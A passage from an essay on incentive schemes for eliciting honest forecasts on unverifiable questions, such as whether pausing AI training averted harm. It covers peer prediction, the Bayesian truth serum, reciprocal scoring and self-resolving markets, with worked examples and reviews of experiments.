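Questions about different developers might have more separate evidence, but then forecasters can score well just by reporting obvious differences between the developers. Suppose half of the questions concern developers that everyone considers reckless, and half concern developers that everyone considers careful. Forecasters who do no research can say "high" for the first half and "low" for the second. They will always agree on the same question and match on only about half of the pairs of different questions, so they score about 0.5, nearly three times what honest forecasters scored in the previous example.

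Forecasters could even base their reports on a feature unrelated to risk, such as the first letter of the developer's name. In *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025) mention a similar strategy in which people grade an essay by its first word.

The bundle also weakens the incentive to report honestly on the question that decides the pause. If the organiser averages the scores from 20 questions and pays $1,000 a point, a forecaster with a low signal loses only about $27 by saying "high" on that question. Paying for that question alone would raise the loss to $533, but forecasters could then all say "high" on it and "low" on the others, and earn the full point without any evidence.

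A more promising bundle would be twenty case files on different AI systems, each with its own decision about whether to pause. The organiser could remove names and dates, choose systems that seem about equally dangerous, and give each forecaster the files in a different order. Forecasters would then find it harder to coordinate on visible features, and no single question would stand out as the one worth lying about. However, they could use only the evidence in the files, not anything they had discovered themselves. Twenty leading systems from the same year may also be too alike for their risks to be independent.

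There is little evidence about how forecasters would respond. In 2020, Mandal and colleagues tested a combination of proper scoring and Correlated Agreement on forecasting questions, but Lehmann finds the results unconvincing. Average errors in every group were larger than random guessing would produce. The experimenters also compared answers with averages from an earlier forecasting tournament, so the participants weren't predicting each other's answers and couldn't have coordinated in the usual way.

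Simulations by Shnayder and colleagues are somewhat more encouraging. Frongillo and colleagues report that the simulated players switched between honesty and fixed answers, and that useful behaviour survived from a wider range of starting points with multi-task scoring than with simple agreement. But the players chose from a short list of strategies, so they couldn't invent the first-letter trick.

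### When forecasters care about more than their average payment

All of these schemes give honest reports the highest reward on average. Forecasters may still have reason to misreport if they dislike risk, or if the organiser attaches a prize or promotion to a high score.

Suppose the organiser compares each forecaster in Han and Tao's example with one randomly chosen peer and gives a bonus to anyone who scores at least 0.9. Only a report of "high" can earn that score, so a forecaster with a low signal has a 40% chance of the bonus if she lies and none if she is honest.

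Zhang and colleagues look for schemes that keep forecasters honest if they prefer higher scores to lower ones, whatever their attitude to risk. Under such a scheme, honesty must give a forecaster at least as good a chance of reaching any given score as lying does. They find that none of three well-known multi-task mechanisms meets this condition without strong assumptions about how signals are related.

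The organiser can fix this with a lottery that turns each score into a chance of winning a fixed prize, from zero for the lowest possible score to certainty for the highest. In the example, a forecaster with a low signal then has a 67% chance of winning if she is honest and 40% if she lies. With a high signal, the chances are 80% and 53%. Anyone who wants the prize should be honest. Miller and colleagues had already suggested such lotteries for people who dislike risk, and Zhang and colleagues prove that the lotteries work for anyone who prefers higher scores.

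The drawback is that luck has more influence on who gets paid. A forecaster who gathers evidence wins about 76% of the time, and one who always says "high" without looking wins 67% of the time, so a single draw is a very poor indicator of who did the work. Zhang and colleagues reduce this noise by dividing the questions into groups and holding a separate lottery for each, but that again requires many questions.

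They also propose enforced agreement, which fixes in advance how many times each answer should appear. If the quota is ten "high" answers in 20 questions and a forecaster gives 14, the organiser randomly changes four of them to "low" before scoring. She then has nothing to gain from overusing the popular answer. In their tests with two possible answers, enforced agreement was usually better at distinguishing effort from guessing than the other schemes that met their condition. With more than two answers, it no longer keeps forecasters honest for every attitude to risk.

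### When two answers are too few for the evidence

Real evidence is rarely just high or low. If the organiser asks only whether the risk is at least 25%, a forecaster who puts it at 26% and one who puts it at 70% must both answer "high". Frongillo and colleagues find that many peer-prediction schemes that work with two possible signals fail when evidence varies continuously.

In the main example, each person's signal is the sum of a shared component and an individual error, both drawn from the same bell curve centred on zero. The organiser pays people for agreeing and asks them to say "high" if their signal is above 0.1. Someone with a signal of 0.11 should say "high", but she thinks there is only about a 48% chance that a peer's signal is above 0.1, so she does better by saying "low".

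Once people just above the line start saying "low", the line effectively moves, perhaps to 0.13. Those just above 0.13 then have the same reason to switch, so the line moves again. Eventually everyone says "low" whatever they know. If the organiser had set the line slightly below zero, everyone would have ended up saying "high" instead. Nobody has to plan this or communicate, so a rule against collusion wouldn't stop it.

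Dasgupta and Ghosh's penalty can prevent this slide, because it makes unanimous answers pay less. But Frongillo and colleagues find that often only one dividing line is then stable, and its position depends on the distribution of evidence. In the bell-curve example, it is at zero. The organiser could ask people to say "high" only when their signal was above 0.1, but over time they would say it whenever their signal was above zero, the average. On the panel, "high" might similarly come to mean "more worried than usual" instead of "at least 25%", which would make it useless for a fixed trigger.

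Offering more than two possible answers lets the organiser regain some control. Frongillo and colleagues suggest asking for "low", "medium" or "high" under Correlated Agreement, then converting those answers to a yes or no. In the bell-curve case, this gives the organiser a wider choice of stable dividing lines.

An organiser who knows how the evidence is distributed can do better. Miller and colleagues prove that people will choose the correct range for their evidence if there are only two underlying possibilities, such as harm and no harm, and stronger signals always point more strongly to the same one. The panel could use four ranges of 25 percentage points, with the first ending at the trigger. The organiser would treat an answer in the lowest range as a belief of 12.5%, and one in the next range as 37.5%. A forecaster who puts the probability at 30% is closer to 37.5%, so the quadratic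 rule pays her more on average for choosing the second range, provided that her peers also choose honestly. The organiser would have to work out beforehand how often forecasters would choose each range if training were dangerous, and how often if it were safe.

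## Bayesian truth serum: paying for answers that are more common than predicted

In 2004 Drazen Prelec of MIT published the Bayesian truth serum, a form of peer prediction that works even if the organiser doesn't know the forecasters' common prior. Each person answers a multiple-choice question and also predicts how many others will choose each answer. An answer earns a high score if it is more common than the group predicted.

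Suppose the organiser asks the hundred forecasters whether the harm would have occurred without the pause. Thirty say yes, although the panel predicted that only twenty would.

### Scoring the answer and the prediction

A forecaster's answer earns an information score:

information score = ln(actual share / predicted share)

The predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions, so predictions of 10% and 40% give 20%. An answer's score is the natural logarithm (ln) of its actual share divided by its predicted share, which is zero when the answer is exactly as common as predicted. Here "yes" scores ln(0.30 / 0.20) = 0.405. If everyone predicted 20% for "yes" and 80% for "no", then "no" scores ln(0.70 / 0.80) = −0.134. At $1,000 a point, each person who answers "yes" earns $405 and each person who answers "no" loses $134.

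Her prediction earns a separate score:

prediction score = x₁ ln(y₁ / x₁) + x₂ ln(y₂ / x₂)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the actual shares of "yes" and "no", and y₁ and y₂ are the shares she predicted. A perfect prediction scores zero, the highest possible score, and a prediction of 20% scores −0.028. Her total score is the information score plus α times the prediction score, where α is a positive weight that the organiser chooses.

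With α equal to 1, each forecaster who answers "yes" receives about $377 in total, and each who answers "no" loses about $162. At this α, the payments across the panel always sum to zero, so the organiser could also pay each forecaster a flat $200 and know in advance that the bill would be $20,000.

Witkowski and Parkes (2014) point out in *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations* that, because of the logarithm, a prediction of 0% or 100% can produce an unlimited loss. A simple precaution is to accept only predictions between 1% and 99%.

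### Why someone in the minority should still be honest

Suppose that, before seeing any evidence, all forecasters think harm and no harm are equally likely. If training would have led to harm, 30% of them find alarming evidence and believe the answer is yes, compared with 10% if training would have been harmless.

A forecaster who finds such evidence raises her estimate of the risk to 75% and expects 25% of the panel to say yes. One who finds none lowers her estimate to about 44% and expects about 19% to say yes. The forecaster who found evidence knows that most of her colleagues will make the lower prediction, so she expects the panel to underestimate how many will say yes, even though she expects most of them to say no. For the same reason, a forecaster who found none expects the panel to underestimate how many will say no.

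| What the forecaster found | Expected information score for "yes", in dollars | Expected information score for "no", in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Alarming evidence | $123 | −$66 |
| No alarming evidence | −$202 | $7 |

These averages assume a very large panel in which everyone else is honest. If harm would have occurred, 30% of the panel say yes and the geometric mean of the predictions is about 20%, much as in the opening example.

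The argument depends on people treating their own opinion as evidence about other people's, which they seem to do. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* (Weaver and Prelec, 2013) cites a 1977 experiment in which Ross, Greene and House asked students whether they would walk around campus wearing a sign that read "Repent". Students who were willing gave higher estimates of how many others would agree. Dozens of later studies found the same pattern.

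The common prior is harder to defend, because strictly it implies that everyone who gives the same answer also makes the same prediction. Weaver and Prelec acknowledge that in practice these predictions vary considerably. For example, the forecaster who has seen an unpublished sabotage test believes the answer is yes, but she expects only 10% of the panel to agree, because nobody else knows about the test. If she expects the panel to predict 20%, a "yes" would cost her $693 and a "no" would earn her $118. As in ordinary peer prediction, the payments can give her a reason to keep the warning to herself.

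### Versions for smaller panels

The proof also requires a panel large enough that one person's answer hardly affects the shares. In Witkowski and Parkes's example of what can go wrong with three people, a person with a high signal puts the chance that a given peer also has a high signal at 76%, and a person with a low signal puts it at 34%.

The formula adds one imaginary "high" and one imaginary "low" to the answers it counts, to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. With only one real answer to count, the measured share of "high" is 67% if the peer says "high" and 33% if the peer says "low". The peer's predictions in those cases were 76% and 34%, so "high" is less common than predicted either way. At $1,000 a point, a forecaster with a high signal expects to lose $450 by being honest and to gain $298 by lying.

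The problem disappears if the panel is large enough, but the size needed depends on the forecasters' prior, which the organiser doesn't know. A hundred forecasters are enough in the example with 30% and 10%.

For yes-or-no questions, Witkowski and Parkes have a version that works with three or more people. Suppose Ines has a high signal, and the organiser scores her answer using her colleagues Tom and Ruth. Tom has a low signal and predicts that 34% of people will say "high". If Ines says "high", the organiser raises Tom's prediction by 34 points, to 68%. If she says "low", the organiser lowers it to zero. If Tom's prediction were above 50%, the adjustment would be its distance from 100%. The organiser then treats the adjusted figure as a forecast that Ruth will say "high" and scores it with the quadratic rule from the running example. Ines also earns a quadratic score for her own prediction.

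If Ines had known both her own signal and Tom's, she would have put the chance that Ruth says "high" at 66%. An honest answer moves the forecast close to 66%, while a lie moves it far away. On average, over the signals Tom might have seen, she earns $790 for an honest answer and $664 for a lie.

No score can be negative, and a hundred forecasters could cost at most $200,000. The organiser can also fix the total in advance by leaving out one forecaster at random and giving that person whatever the others don't earn. The forecasters then can't raise their average payment by all giving the same answer.

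*Honesty via Choice-Matching* (Cvitanić, Prelec and colleagues, 2019) uses a simpler principle that also handles questions with more than two answers. Part of a forecaster's payment depends on how well she predicts the panel's answers. The rest depends on how well other people who chose her answer predicted them. An alarmed forecaster thinks her own prediction of 25% is the best available and expects other alarmed forecasters to make it too, so she wants to be in their group.

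A panel member receives nothing unless at least one other member chooses each possible answer. The panel therefore can't profit by unanimously answering "yes", but it also goes unpaid when its members honestly agree. The panel needs at least two more members than there are possible answers. Only some members have to make predictions, and the rest can earn the average score of those who gave the same answer.

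Cvitanić and colleagues recognise that people may join a group because they think its members predict better. In a survey about occupations, for example, someone might claim to be a labour economist for this reason. On the panel, a forecaster could earn more by saying yes, whatever she believed, if she thought that her alarmed colleagues had studied everyone's opinions more closely.

Choice matching also gives forecasters very little reason to be honest when the groups make similar predictions. The table uses the earlier example, in which alarmed forecasters predict 25% and the others about 19%.

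| Scheme, at $1,000 a point | Expected loss if an alarmed forecaster says "no" | Expected loss if an unalarmed forecaster says "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Original serum, very large panel | $190 | $209 |
| Witkowski and Parkes' version | $37 | $9 |
| Choice matching, quadratic rule, equal weights | $2 | $2 |

The organiser could raise the rate per point, but choice matching would need a rate nearly a hundred times higher to equal the original serum in this example. A $2 loss would not deter forecasters who care about the pause itself. They could also collude to manipulate both the predictions and the answers.

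### Turning a probability into a multiple-choice answer

In the example, forecasters who answer "no" still put the risk at 44%, above the 25% trigger for a pause. So 70% of the panel could say the harm would not have occurred even though everyone thought the pause was justified. The organiser should instead ask, before the decision, whether the chance of harm without a pause is at least 25%.

If the trigger depends on the panel's median forecast, this question is enough to decide whether to pause, because the median reaches 25% when at least half the panel says yes. But, as in peer prediction, a yes or no doesn't show how high each forecaster thinks the risk is. If 60 forecasters put the risk at 10% and 40 put it at 90%, the median is 10% and the average is 42%, but the organiser would see only that 40 people said yes.

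Forecasters' payments also depend least on honesty when their estimates are close to the cutoff between two answers, which is where honesty matters most to the decision. Someone who puts the risk at 26% and someone who puts it at 24% have probably seen similar evidence, so they should expect similar answers from their colleagues. Neither would therefore expect to lose much by choosing the other answer.

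More answer bands would preserve more detail from each forecast, but people would have to predict the share in every band, and chance would affect the scores more. For example, if the panel predicts 2% for a band and five people out of a hundred choose it, each of the five earns $916, but if only two choose it, they earn nothing. *Collective Revelation* describes a related mechanism for estimates such as the prevalence of a disease. It is designed to reward honest predictions without needing an outcome and to give better-informed experts more weight.

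### Did the formula work, or the promise that honesty pays?

Weaver and Prelec tested the serum by asking people which names and terms they recognised. A third of the items were made up, so anyone who claimed to recognise one of those was lying, careless or mistaken. In the first experiment, 133 people answered 72 questions. Weaver and Prelec told some of them that a scoring method published in *Science* rewarded honesty and that the third of participants with the highest scores would each receive $25. In the control group, a random third received $25. Half of each group also earned ten cents for every item they claimed to recognise.

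In the second experiment, with 117 people and 60 items, the payment for each answer depended on its information score, and people saw what they had earned after every item. The reward for claiming to recognise something rose to 25 cents.

| Share of invented items that people claimed to recognise | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 20% | 24% |
| Paid to claim recognition | 42% | 55% |
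| Serum | 14% | 13% |
| Serum, and paid to claim recognition | 14% | 16% |

These effects are large, and claims to recognise real items hardly fell. But participants had heard that honesty would pay. Lehmann calls telling participants this the "intimidation method" and argues that it could work even if the organiser never applied the formula.

In the third experiment, Weaver and Prelec removed the promise and told 27 people only that their payments would depend on their own answers and on those of earlier participants. The 27 made no predictions, and their payments came from scores calculated in the second experiment. Overall, they claimed to recognise 19% of the invented items, compared with 24% in the earlier control group and 13% in the earlier serum group. They made fewer false claims as they went along, and over the last quarter of the items they made fewer than either earlier group,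 though only the difference from the control group was statistically significant.

This is the clearest evidence that the formula itself can change behaviour. It comes from 27 people who received feedback on 60 items, whereas a panel deciding on one pause answers one question. The payments were also fixed, so participants didn't have to consider whether others were honest. Others' honesty matters because the formula can reward exaggeration once enough people exaggerate. When Weaver and Prelec calculated scores for people in the first experiment who had been paid only to claim recognition, claiming to know an invented item scored better than admitting ignorance.

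A fourth experiment compared the serum with a signed oath to tell the truth. All 70 participants also earned money for claiming to recognize items. Those under oath claimed to know 52% of the invented items, compared with 21% in the serum group. The serum group had again been told that honesty paid, so the lower rate could be due to that message rather than the scoring formula.

In the fifth experiment, 114 people voted on whether everyone in their group should give $4 to an American arts agency. Support was 44% when the vote was binding and 76% when it was hypothetical. Adding the serum to the hypothetical vote brought support down to 47%, or 50% among people who had first practised on the recognition task. But a vote in favour had the higher information score in both serum groups. The formula therefore paid more for the answer that people had moved away from, so the promise explains the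 change better than the payments do.

Barrage and Lee found a weaker effect in a similar experiment in 2010. Lehmann reports that 40% of participants supported real donations and 81% supported hypothetical ones, and that the serum lowered the hypothetical figure only to 66%. Warning people that respondents usually exaggerate their support in hypothetical questions worked just as well.

Frank, Cebrian and colleagues (2017), in *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*, used tasks with a known distribution of honest answers. People flipped coins and rolled dice at home, and earned more for reporting heads or high numbers. One group was told that an algorithm could detect honesty and that the top third would receive a 50-cent bonus. Another group was told the same and also saw their scores during the task. Being told this reduced exaggeration, but Lehmann notes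 that seeing the scores added little.

The formula could hardly have caused this result. Everyone knows that a fair coin lands heads half the time, so people learn nothing about others' flips from their own and have no reason to expect a higher score for reporting honestly. Frank and colleagues also tried the serum on a marketing question. The answers changed, but nobody could know whether they had become more honest.

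Cvitanić and colleagues point out that a 2012 survey by John, Loewenstein and Prelec also told people that honesty would be rewarded. More than 2,000 psychologists answered anonymous questions about their own questionable research practices. The incentive increased admissions, most of all for practices that respondents considered harder to defend. This would be expected if people were answering more honestly, but the researchers had no record of what each psychologist had done.

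The promise may therefore be useful in surveys, but it is a weak basis for a pause. Lehmann stresses that it is true only if the serum's assumptions hold and other people are honest. Professional forecasters with thousands of dollars at stake would probably study the formula and discover these conditions.

### Honest answers can still be wrong

Some of Weaver and Prelec's made-up items seem to have fooled people who were trying to be honest. In the second experiment, 54% of the serum group claimed to recognise "interjunction", a made-up language term that resembles "interjection", and 43% claimed to know a third *Sister Act* film that doesn't exist. The serum barely changed these rates, presumably because people believed their answers.

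Forecasters can make the same kind of mistake. Lehmann describes a 2018 study in which Lee and co-authors promised to reward people for honesty and asked them to predict American football games. Even those who called themselves extremely knowledgeable did slightly worse than media experts.

Scores can still indicate knowledge when people answer many questions. Across the 60 items in Weaver and Prelec's second experiment, people's total information scores correlated at 0.69 with their ability to tell real items from invented ones. Cvitanić and colleagues explain that under the serum's assumptions, the highest-scoring people also have the beliefs closest to the truth, so the scores can sometimes correct a mistaken majority.

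In the example with 30% and 10%, an organiser who knew those rates and saw 30% of a large panel say yes could conclude that the harm would have occurred, even though 70% said no. But that conclusion depends on forecasters having found their evidence independently. Suppose instead that 20 of 100 forecasters would have said yes anyway, and ten more did so after reading the same mistaken article. The share is again 30%, the prediction is still 20%, and each "yes" earns the same $405.

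## Reciprocal scoring and self-resolving markets: paying for closeness to other forecasts

Developers can use the truth serum to learn how many forecasters put the risk at 25% or more, but not how high each puts it. In reciprocal scoring, forecasters report the probability itself. Karger and colleagues designed it for questions that will never resolve. The organiser divides the forecasters into separate teams and pays each person for being close to the other team's median.

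On the panel, there could be two teams of fifty and a version of the usual quadratic rule:

reward = 1 − (p − m)²

Here p is a forecaster's report and m is the other team's median. If m is 30%, a report of 30% earns $1,000 and a report of 20% or 40% earns $990. The organiser can pay everyone on the day the forecasts close, whether or not training pauses, and doesn't need to know the forecasters' prior.

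The scheme is also easy to explain. Lehmann thinks there is so little evidence about schemes of this kind mainly because most are complex and people don't respond to incentives they can't understand.

The drawback is that m is an opinion, so a forecaster earns the most by reporting what she expects the other team's median to be on average. She will be honest only if she expects that median to match her own belief.

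### Is one diligent forecaster enough?

Karger and colleagues recognise that forecasters could agree without doing any work. In their example, Anna, Bob and Charlie each predict how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. Someone who makes no effort says zero, someone who does a quick search says 100 million, and someone who builds a serious model says 500 million. All three win a large prize if their answers match, and otherwise nobody wins. Agreeing on any of these answers is then an equilibrium, including zero.

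Now suppose Anna always does the work, and Bob and Charlie know that someone in the group does. The prize is worth the effort, and everybody who does the work reaches the same answer. Karger and colleagues argue that this leaves 500 million as the only equilibrium, because someone who skips the work can never match Anna's answer.

This isn't quite right, because Anna's diligence doesn't rule out Bob and Charlie both saying zero. They would win nothing, but if only one of them switched, he would do a lot of work and still win nothing, because all three answers have to match. This trap is less tempting than the original one, in which three lazy people collected the full prize, and Bob can escape it if he thinks Charlie will probably do the work.

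The argument is even weaker for the payment that Karger and colleagues recommend in practice, which uses the other team's median. Suppose 49 people on each team guess 10%, and one person on each team does the research and says 30%. Both medians are 10%, so the guessers earn $1,000 each and the two researchers earn $960 each. A team's median reaches 30% only if at least 26 of its 50 members do the research, so an organiser who relies on diligence needs it from most of each team.

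Karger and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that prizes increase effort. Each forecaster wants to minimise

α(f − θ)² + π(f − f̄)² + C(e).

Here f is her forecast, θ is the truth and f̄ is everyone's average forecast. α is how much she cares about being right for its own sake, π is the size of the prize for being close to the others, and C(e) is what her effort e adds to her loss. Effort e gives her evidence with a variance of 1/e. With very many forecasters whose errors are independent, the average forecast equals the truth, so an honest forecaster expects a total loss of (α + π)/e + C(e). If C(e) = e, her best choice is e = √(α + π). When α is 1, raising π from 0 to 3 doubles her effort from 1 to 2.

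But this model assumes that forecasters consider every answer equally likely before they see any evidence. Real forecasters usually share some idea of the answer beforehand, and they can hedge towards it.

### Hedging towards what the other team already thinks

The earlier truth serum example shows how much this matters. Alarmed forecasters make up 30% of the panel if training would lead to harm and 10% if it wouldn't. They put the risk at 75%, and the rest put it at about 44%.

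Suppose the members of the other team report honestly but never talk to each other. Alarmed forecasters will almost certainly be a minority, so the team's median will be 44% whether or not training is dangerous. An alarmed forecaster who wants to match that median should say 44%.

If the other team pools its evidence instead, its median becomes far more informative. Fifteen alarming findings among fifty people would put the median close to 100%, and five would put it close to zero. An alarmed forecaster would then expect the median to be about 73% on average, so her best report is close to her belief of 75%.

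Reciprocal scoring therefore relies heavily on team discussion, and Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share information freely. In their example, a forecaster has read an untranslated article. If each of the fifty people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding it, the chance that all of them miss it is only about 0.5%, so she should take the article into account.

That calculation holds only if the chances are independent and the person who finds the article persuades the rest of the team. Neither is likely for the unpublished sabotage test from the earlier examples. If a company keeps the test secret, all fifty people miss it. Suppose a forecaster who knows about the test puts the risk at 60%. She thinks the other team has a 20% chance of hearing about it. She expects that team's median to be 60% if it hears and 30% if it doesn't, so her best report is 36%.

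Reciprocal scoring can also hide disagreement that discussion would not remove. If 60 forecasters put the risk at 2% and 40 put it at 40%, the other team's median will nearly always be 2%, so the 40 worried forecasters score best by reporting about 3%. Honest reports would give the same overall median, and there would be no pause either way. But the panel would look nearly unanimous to developers, even though two-fifths of it was seriously alarmed.

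Karger and colleagues address this by recruiting people with strong track records. They argue that if everyone knows the other team is well calibrated, expecting it to be biased is no longer a good strategy. But those records come from subjects such as elections, economic output and pandemics, so two camps of skilled forecasters could still each think the other was wrong about AI.

If a panel is divided, it might be better for the organiser to pay forecasters for predicting the median forecast of each school of thought, so that a minority view has its own median. Karger and colleagues describe work by Scoblic and co-authors, who identified four schools of thought about China and argued that the best forecasters would be good at predicting what each school would say. For an AI panel, the organiser would have to decide which schools exist and how much weight each should have in the decision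 to pause.

### Predicting a panel of superforecasters

Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on questions with real outcomes so they could check the forecasts. In June 2021, they asked people recruited online to make ten predictions for the end of the month, including COVID-19 cases in New York, the price of oil and the temperature in Sydney. After exclusions, they had 1,284 participants in three randomly assigned groups.

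Everyone received $5. In one group, the five people with the best Brier scores would each win $100. In the reciprocal group, the $100 prizes would go to the five people whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of superforecasters, who had outstanding records in earlier tournaments. The control group had a random draw for the same prizes.

The main measure was the squared error of each person's middle estimate. The secondary measure also used their estimates of how low or high the answer might be. Karger and colleagues rescaled both so that the control group's mean was zero and lower numbers meant greater accuracy.

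| Group | People | Median error, middle estimate | Median error, all estimates | Median time spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 minutes |
| Brier scoring | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 minutes |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 minutes |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 minutes |

Both paid groups were clearly more accurate than the control group. The two scored about the same on the main measure (p = 0.40), but the Brier scoring group did better on the secondary measure (p = 0.03), so reciprocal scoring may be slightly worse at getting people to describe their uncertainty.

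This is good evidence that people will work harder to match a respected panel than for a random prize. The prizes averaged only about $1.17 per person, which makes the result more impressive.

Karger and colleagues' experiment doesn't show that two teams scored against each other will forecast honestly. Lehmann points out that the participants were predicting the forecasts of a separate panel of superforecasters, whom they probably assumed were much more accurate than they were. Karger and colleagues scored that panel against real outcomes, so the participants couldn't settle on an easy answer and expect the panel's forecasts to move to match it. After a pause, nobody could score the superforecasters against real outcomes either.

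The instructions also told people that the best way to win was to be as accurate as possible, and most of them seem to have made ordinary forecasts as a result. For new COVID-19 cases in India, for example, the reciprocal group's median was about 122,000. That was close to the Brier group's median of about 118,000 and well above the roughly 75,000 forecast by the superforecasters whom the reciprocal group was supposed to match. As with the truth serum, it is hard to separate the effect of the payment from the effect of being told that honesty is the best way to earn it.

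Nor did any participant have a reason to want a particular answer. Nobody's job depended on the temperature in Sydney.

### Thirteen COVID-19 policies

The second study more closely resembles a decision about a pause. In the summer of 2020, Karger and colleagues recruited two teams of a dozen forecasters with excellent records. They asked both teams how many Americans would die of COVID-19, and how many would die under each of 11 policies and two combinations of policies. Members worked alone for four days, then could discuss the questions with their own team for ten days. Each person's bonus depended on how close their forecasts were to the other team's medians.

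The two teams ranked the policies in much the same order. The correlation between their rankings was 0.83 for lives saved in 2020 and 0.85 for 2021, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

Their answers were also fairly coherent. They expected a three-week stay-at-home order to save 27,500 lives in 2020, a mask mandate to save 20,750, and free masks to save 16,500. Their forecast for all three together was 48,000, less than the sum of 64,750, which makes sense if the policies would prevent some of the same infections.

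Later research supported some of the forecasters' rankings. For instance, a European study also found that banning only large gatherings was among the least effective measures. But the forecasters ranked the stay-at-home order as the best single policy, and several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders. Karger and colleagues suggest that the order in their question was stricter than most real ones.

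The forecasts of total deaths provide a firmer check, and they were much too low. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, and the actual figure was just under 379,000. For 2021, the forecasters expected about 110,000 deaths and gave only a 5% chance of more than 300,000, but the country had recorded nearly 317,000 by the end of September. Somebody who had correctly predicted a very high toll for 2021 would probably have lost part of their bonus for disagreeing with the other team.

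So two independent teams can agree closely and both be wrong. The teams in this study read many of the same epidemiological models and news stories, which alone could have produced much of their agreement. The study also had no group paid in a different way, so it can't show whether reciprocal scoring improved the forecasts.

Karger and colleagues asked the forecasters afterwards whether they had been honest. Of the 19 who completed the survey, 12 said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said they sometimes hadn't, and estimated that their reports differed from their beliefs by about 15% on average. Seven people said they had treated their own team's median as a good guide to the other team's, even if it was objectively inaccurate. Four thought the other team might be biased, and three thought they themselves might have information the other team lacked.

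The theory predicts these distortions, though most of the group resisted them. Karger and colleagues also suggest using the method for existential risks. People may have stronger prior opinions and less shared data about those risks than they had about COVID-19, so I expect these problems to be worse there.

### A market that settles on its last forecast

A self-resolving market also pays forecasters for closeness to another forecast, but they take turns instead of working in two teams. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes that each trader see all the earlier forecasts and then report a new one. After each report, the market has a small random chance of closing. When it closes, the last trader's forecast stands in for the outcome.

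Each earlier trader earns

r ln(p / s) + (1 − r) ln((1 − p) / (1 − s)).

Here s is the forecast before her trade, p is the forecast after it, and r is the last trader's forecast. Suppose she moves the forecast from 20% to 30%. If the last trader says 28%, she earns 0.28 × 0.405 − 0.72 × 0.134, or about 0.017. If the last trader says 20%, she loses about 0.026. At $1,000 a point, that is a gain of $17 or a loss of $26. She breaks even if the last forecast is about 24.8%. Her best report is the average value she expects for the last forecast.

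The final few traders receive a flat fee instead. Because the market closes at random, no trader knows whether she will be one of them, so even the last trader has the same reason as everyone else to report carefully.

Like other markets that pay for improvement, this one is cheap for the organiser. If it opens at 20%, the scored traders can receive at most about $1,609 in total. But a trader whose evidence justifies moving the forecast from 20% to 30% expects to earn only about $28, so the organiser would have to raise the stakes considerably to pay for serious research.

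### Why the last trader needs independent evidence

Traders can influence the forecast that determines their pay. In an example from Srinivasan and colleagues, the market stands at 50%, and the first trader's evidence, which could have pointed to either 49% or 99%, points to 49%. The next trader knows almost nothing and will roughly repeat the first one's report. If that second trader is also the last, the first earns almost nothing by reporting 49% but about $640 by claiming 99%, because the second trader believes her.

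The flat fee prevents this by putting other traders between a scored trader and the last one. If enough of them have their own evidence, they will correct a false report before the market closes.

How many people that takes depends on how informative their evidence is. Srinivasan and colleagues measure this with the Bhattacharyya coefficient, which shows how similar the evidence looks with and without the harm. In the peer prediction example, forecasters received high signals 85% of the time if training would lead to harm and 45% of the time if it wouldn't. The coefficient is

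√(0.85 × 0.45) + √(0.15 × 0.55) = 0.906.

A value of 1 would mean the evidence was useless. There is a limit on how far a false report can shift the expected final forecast, and each further trader multiplies that limit by this value, so it halves about every seven traders. According to their formula, 31 later traders are enough to guarantee that honesty pays best. With the weaker evidence from the truth serum example, the guarantee takes 152, more than the whole panel, although fewer might be enough in practice.

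The traders' evidence also has to be independent, conditional on whether the harm would occur. If 31 traders have all read the same five reports, they can't correct a false claim much better than five people could. Ordinary prediction markets need a similar assumption to guarantee that traders report honestly right away, but they still settle on a real outcome if the assumption fails.

A panel of a hundred is rather small for this design. If the market has a 1% chance of closing after each report, it will last for a hundred traders on average. But it has a 27% chance of closing within the first 31, in which case everyone gets the flat fee and nobody is scored. It also has a 37% chance of still being open after all hundred have traded. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest that an organiser with enough trusted people could put them at the end instead, which would make controlling the last trades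 even more important.

They also consider two separate markets, each of which settles on the other's forecast. Traders then can't mislead the people who determine their pay, but they have the same reason to hedge as under reciprocal scoring. Each market also collects only half the evidence.

### What empty agreement pays

With simple peer prediction, a panel could earn more by all saying "high" than by being honest. A self-resolving market removes that reward because it pays for changing the forecast in the right direction. If the market opens at 20% and everyone repeats 20%, all the scored traders earn zero.

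If everyone agrees to say 60%, the first trader still earns about $382 for moving the forecast from 20%. The others earn nothing except the flat fees paid to the final traders, so those fees should be modest.

Empty agreement remains an equilibrium, since nobody gains by being the only one to leave it. It is less attractive than honesty if gathering evidence takes no effort, but earning nothing for no work could still be better than earning $28 for a week of research.

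The organiser also has to use the same final forecast to score everyone. Scoring each trader against the forecast a fixed number of places after hers would get her paid sooner, but traders could then alternate between extreme forecasts. If that number is even, each trader reverses the previous forecast and still agrees with the one that determines her pay. Even if the organiser limited forecasts to between 1% and 99%, each trader would earn about $4,500 without providing any information.

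### When traders start from different beliefs

Srinivasan and colleagues' proof assumes a common prior, and so does the argument that diligent forecasters will all reach the same answer. Suppose a trader has evidence that moves her from 20% to 30%, but she expects later traders to dismiss it and return the forecast to 20%. Even if she is right about the evidence, she would expect to lose $26 by reporting 30% and nothing by leaving the forecast alone, so she has a financial incentive to keep quiet.

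In *Carroll Mechanisms*, Brown and McCormick (2026) considered self-resolving markets for a system in which groups debate claims and make decisions. They needed a way to settle whether one claim is relevant to another, which no outside event can decide. They concluded that the markets need a common prior to be truthful, though they think the markets might still be useful without that guarantee.

Experiments are needed to show whether self-resolving markets would be useful. Srinivasan and colleagues offer only theory, and they call tests with real people the most important next step. They also leave open what happens when traders dislike risk or have to pay for their evidence, and both conditions would apply to a panel on AI.

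Forecasts about whether scientific findings will replicate often don't need to be settled on a final price, although they are natural candidates for it because nobody will ever repeat most studies. Lehmann notes that ordinary scoring can keep forecasters honest about ten studies as long as there is some chance that researchers will repeat at least one of them. If a pause follows every alarm, there is no chance of checking even one of the alarms.

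## How interested forecasters can collude against these schemes

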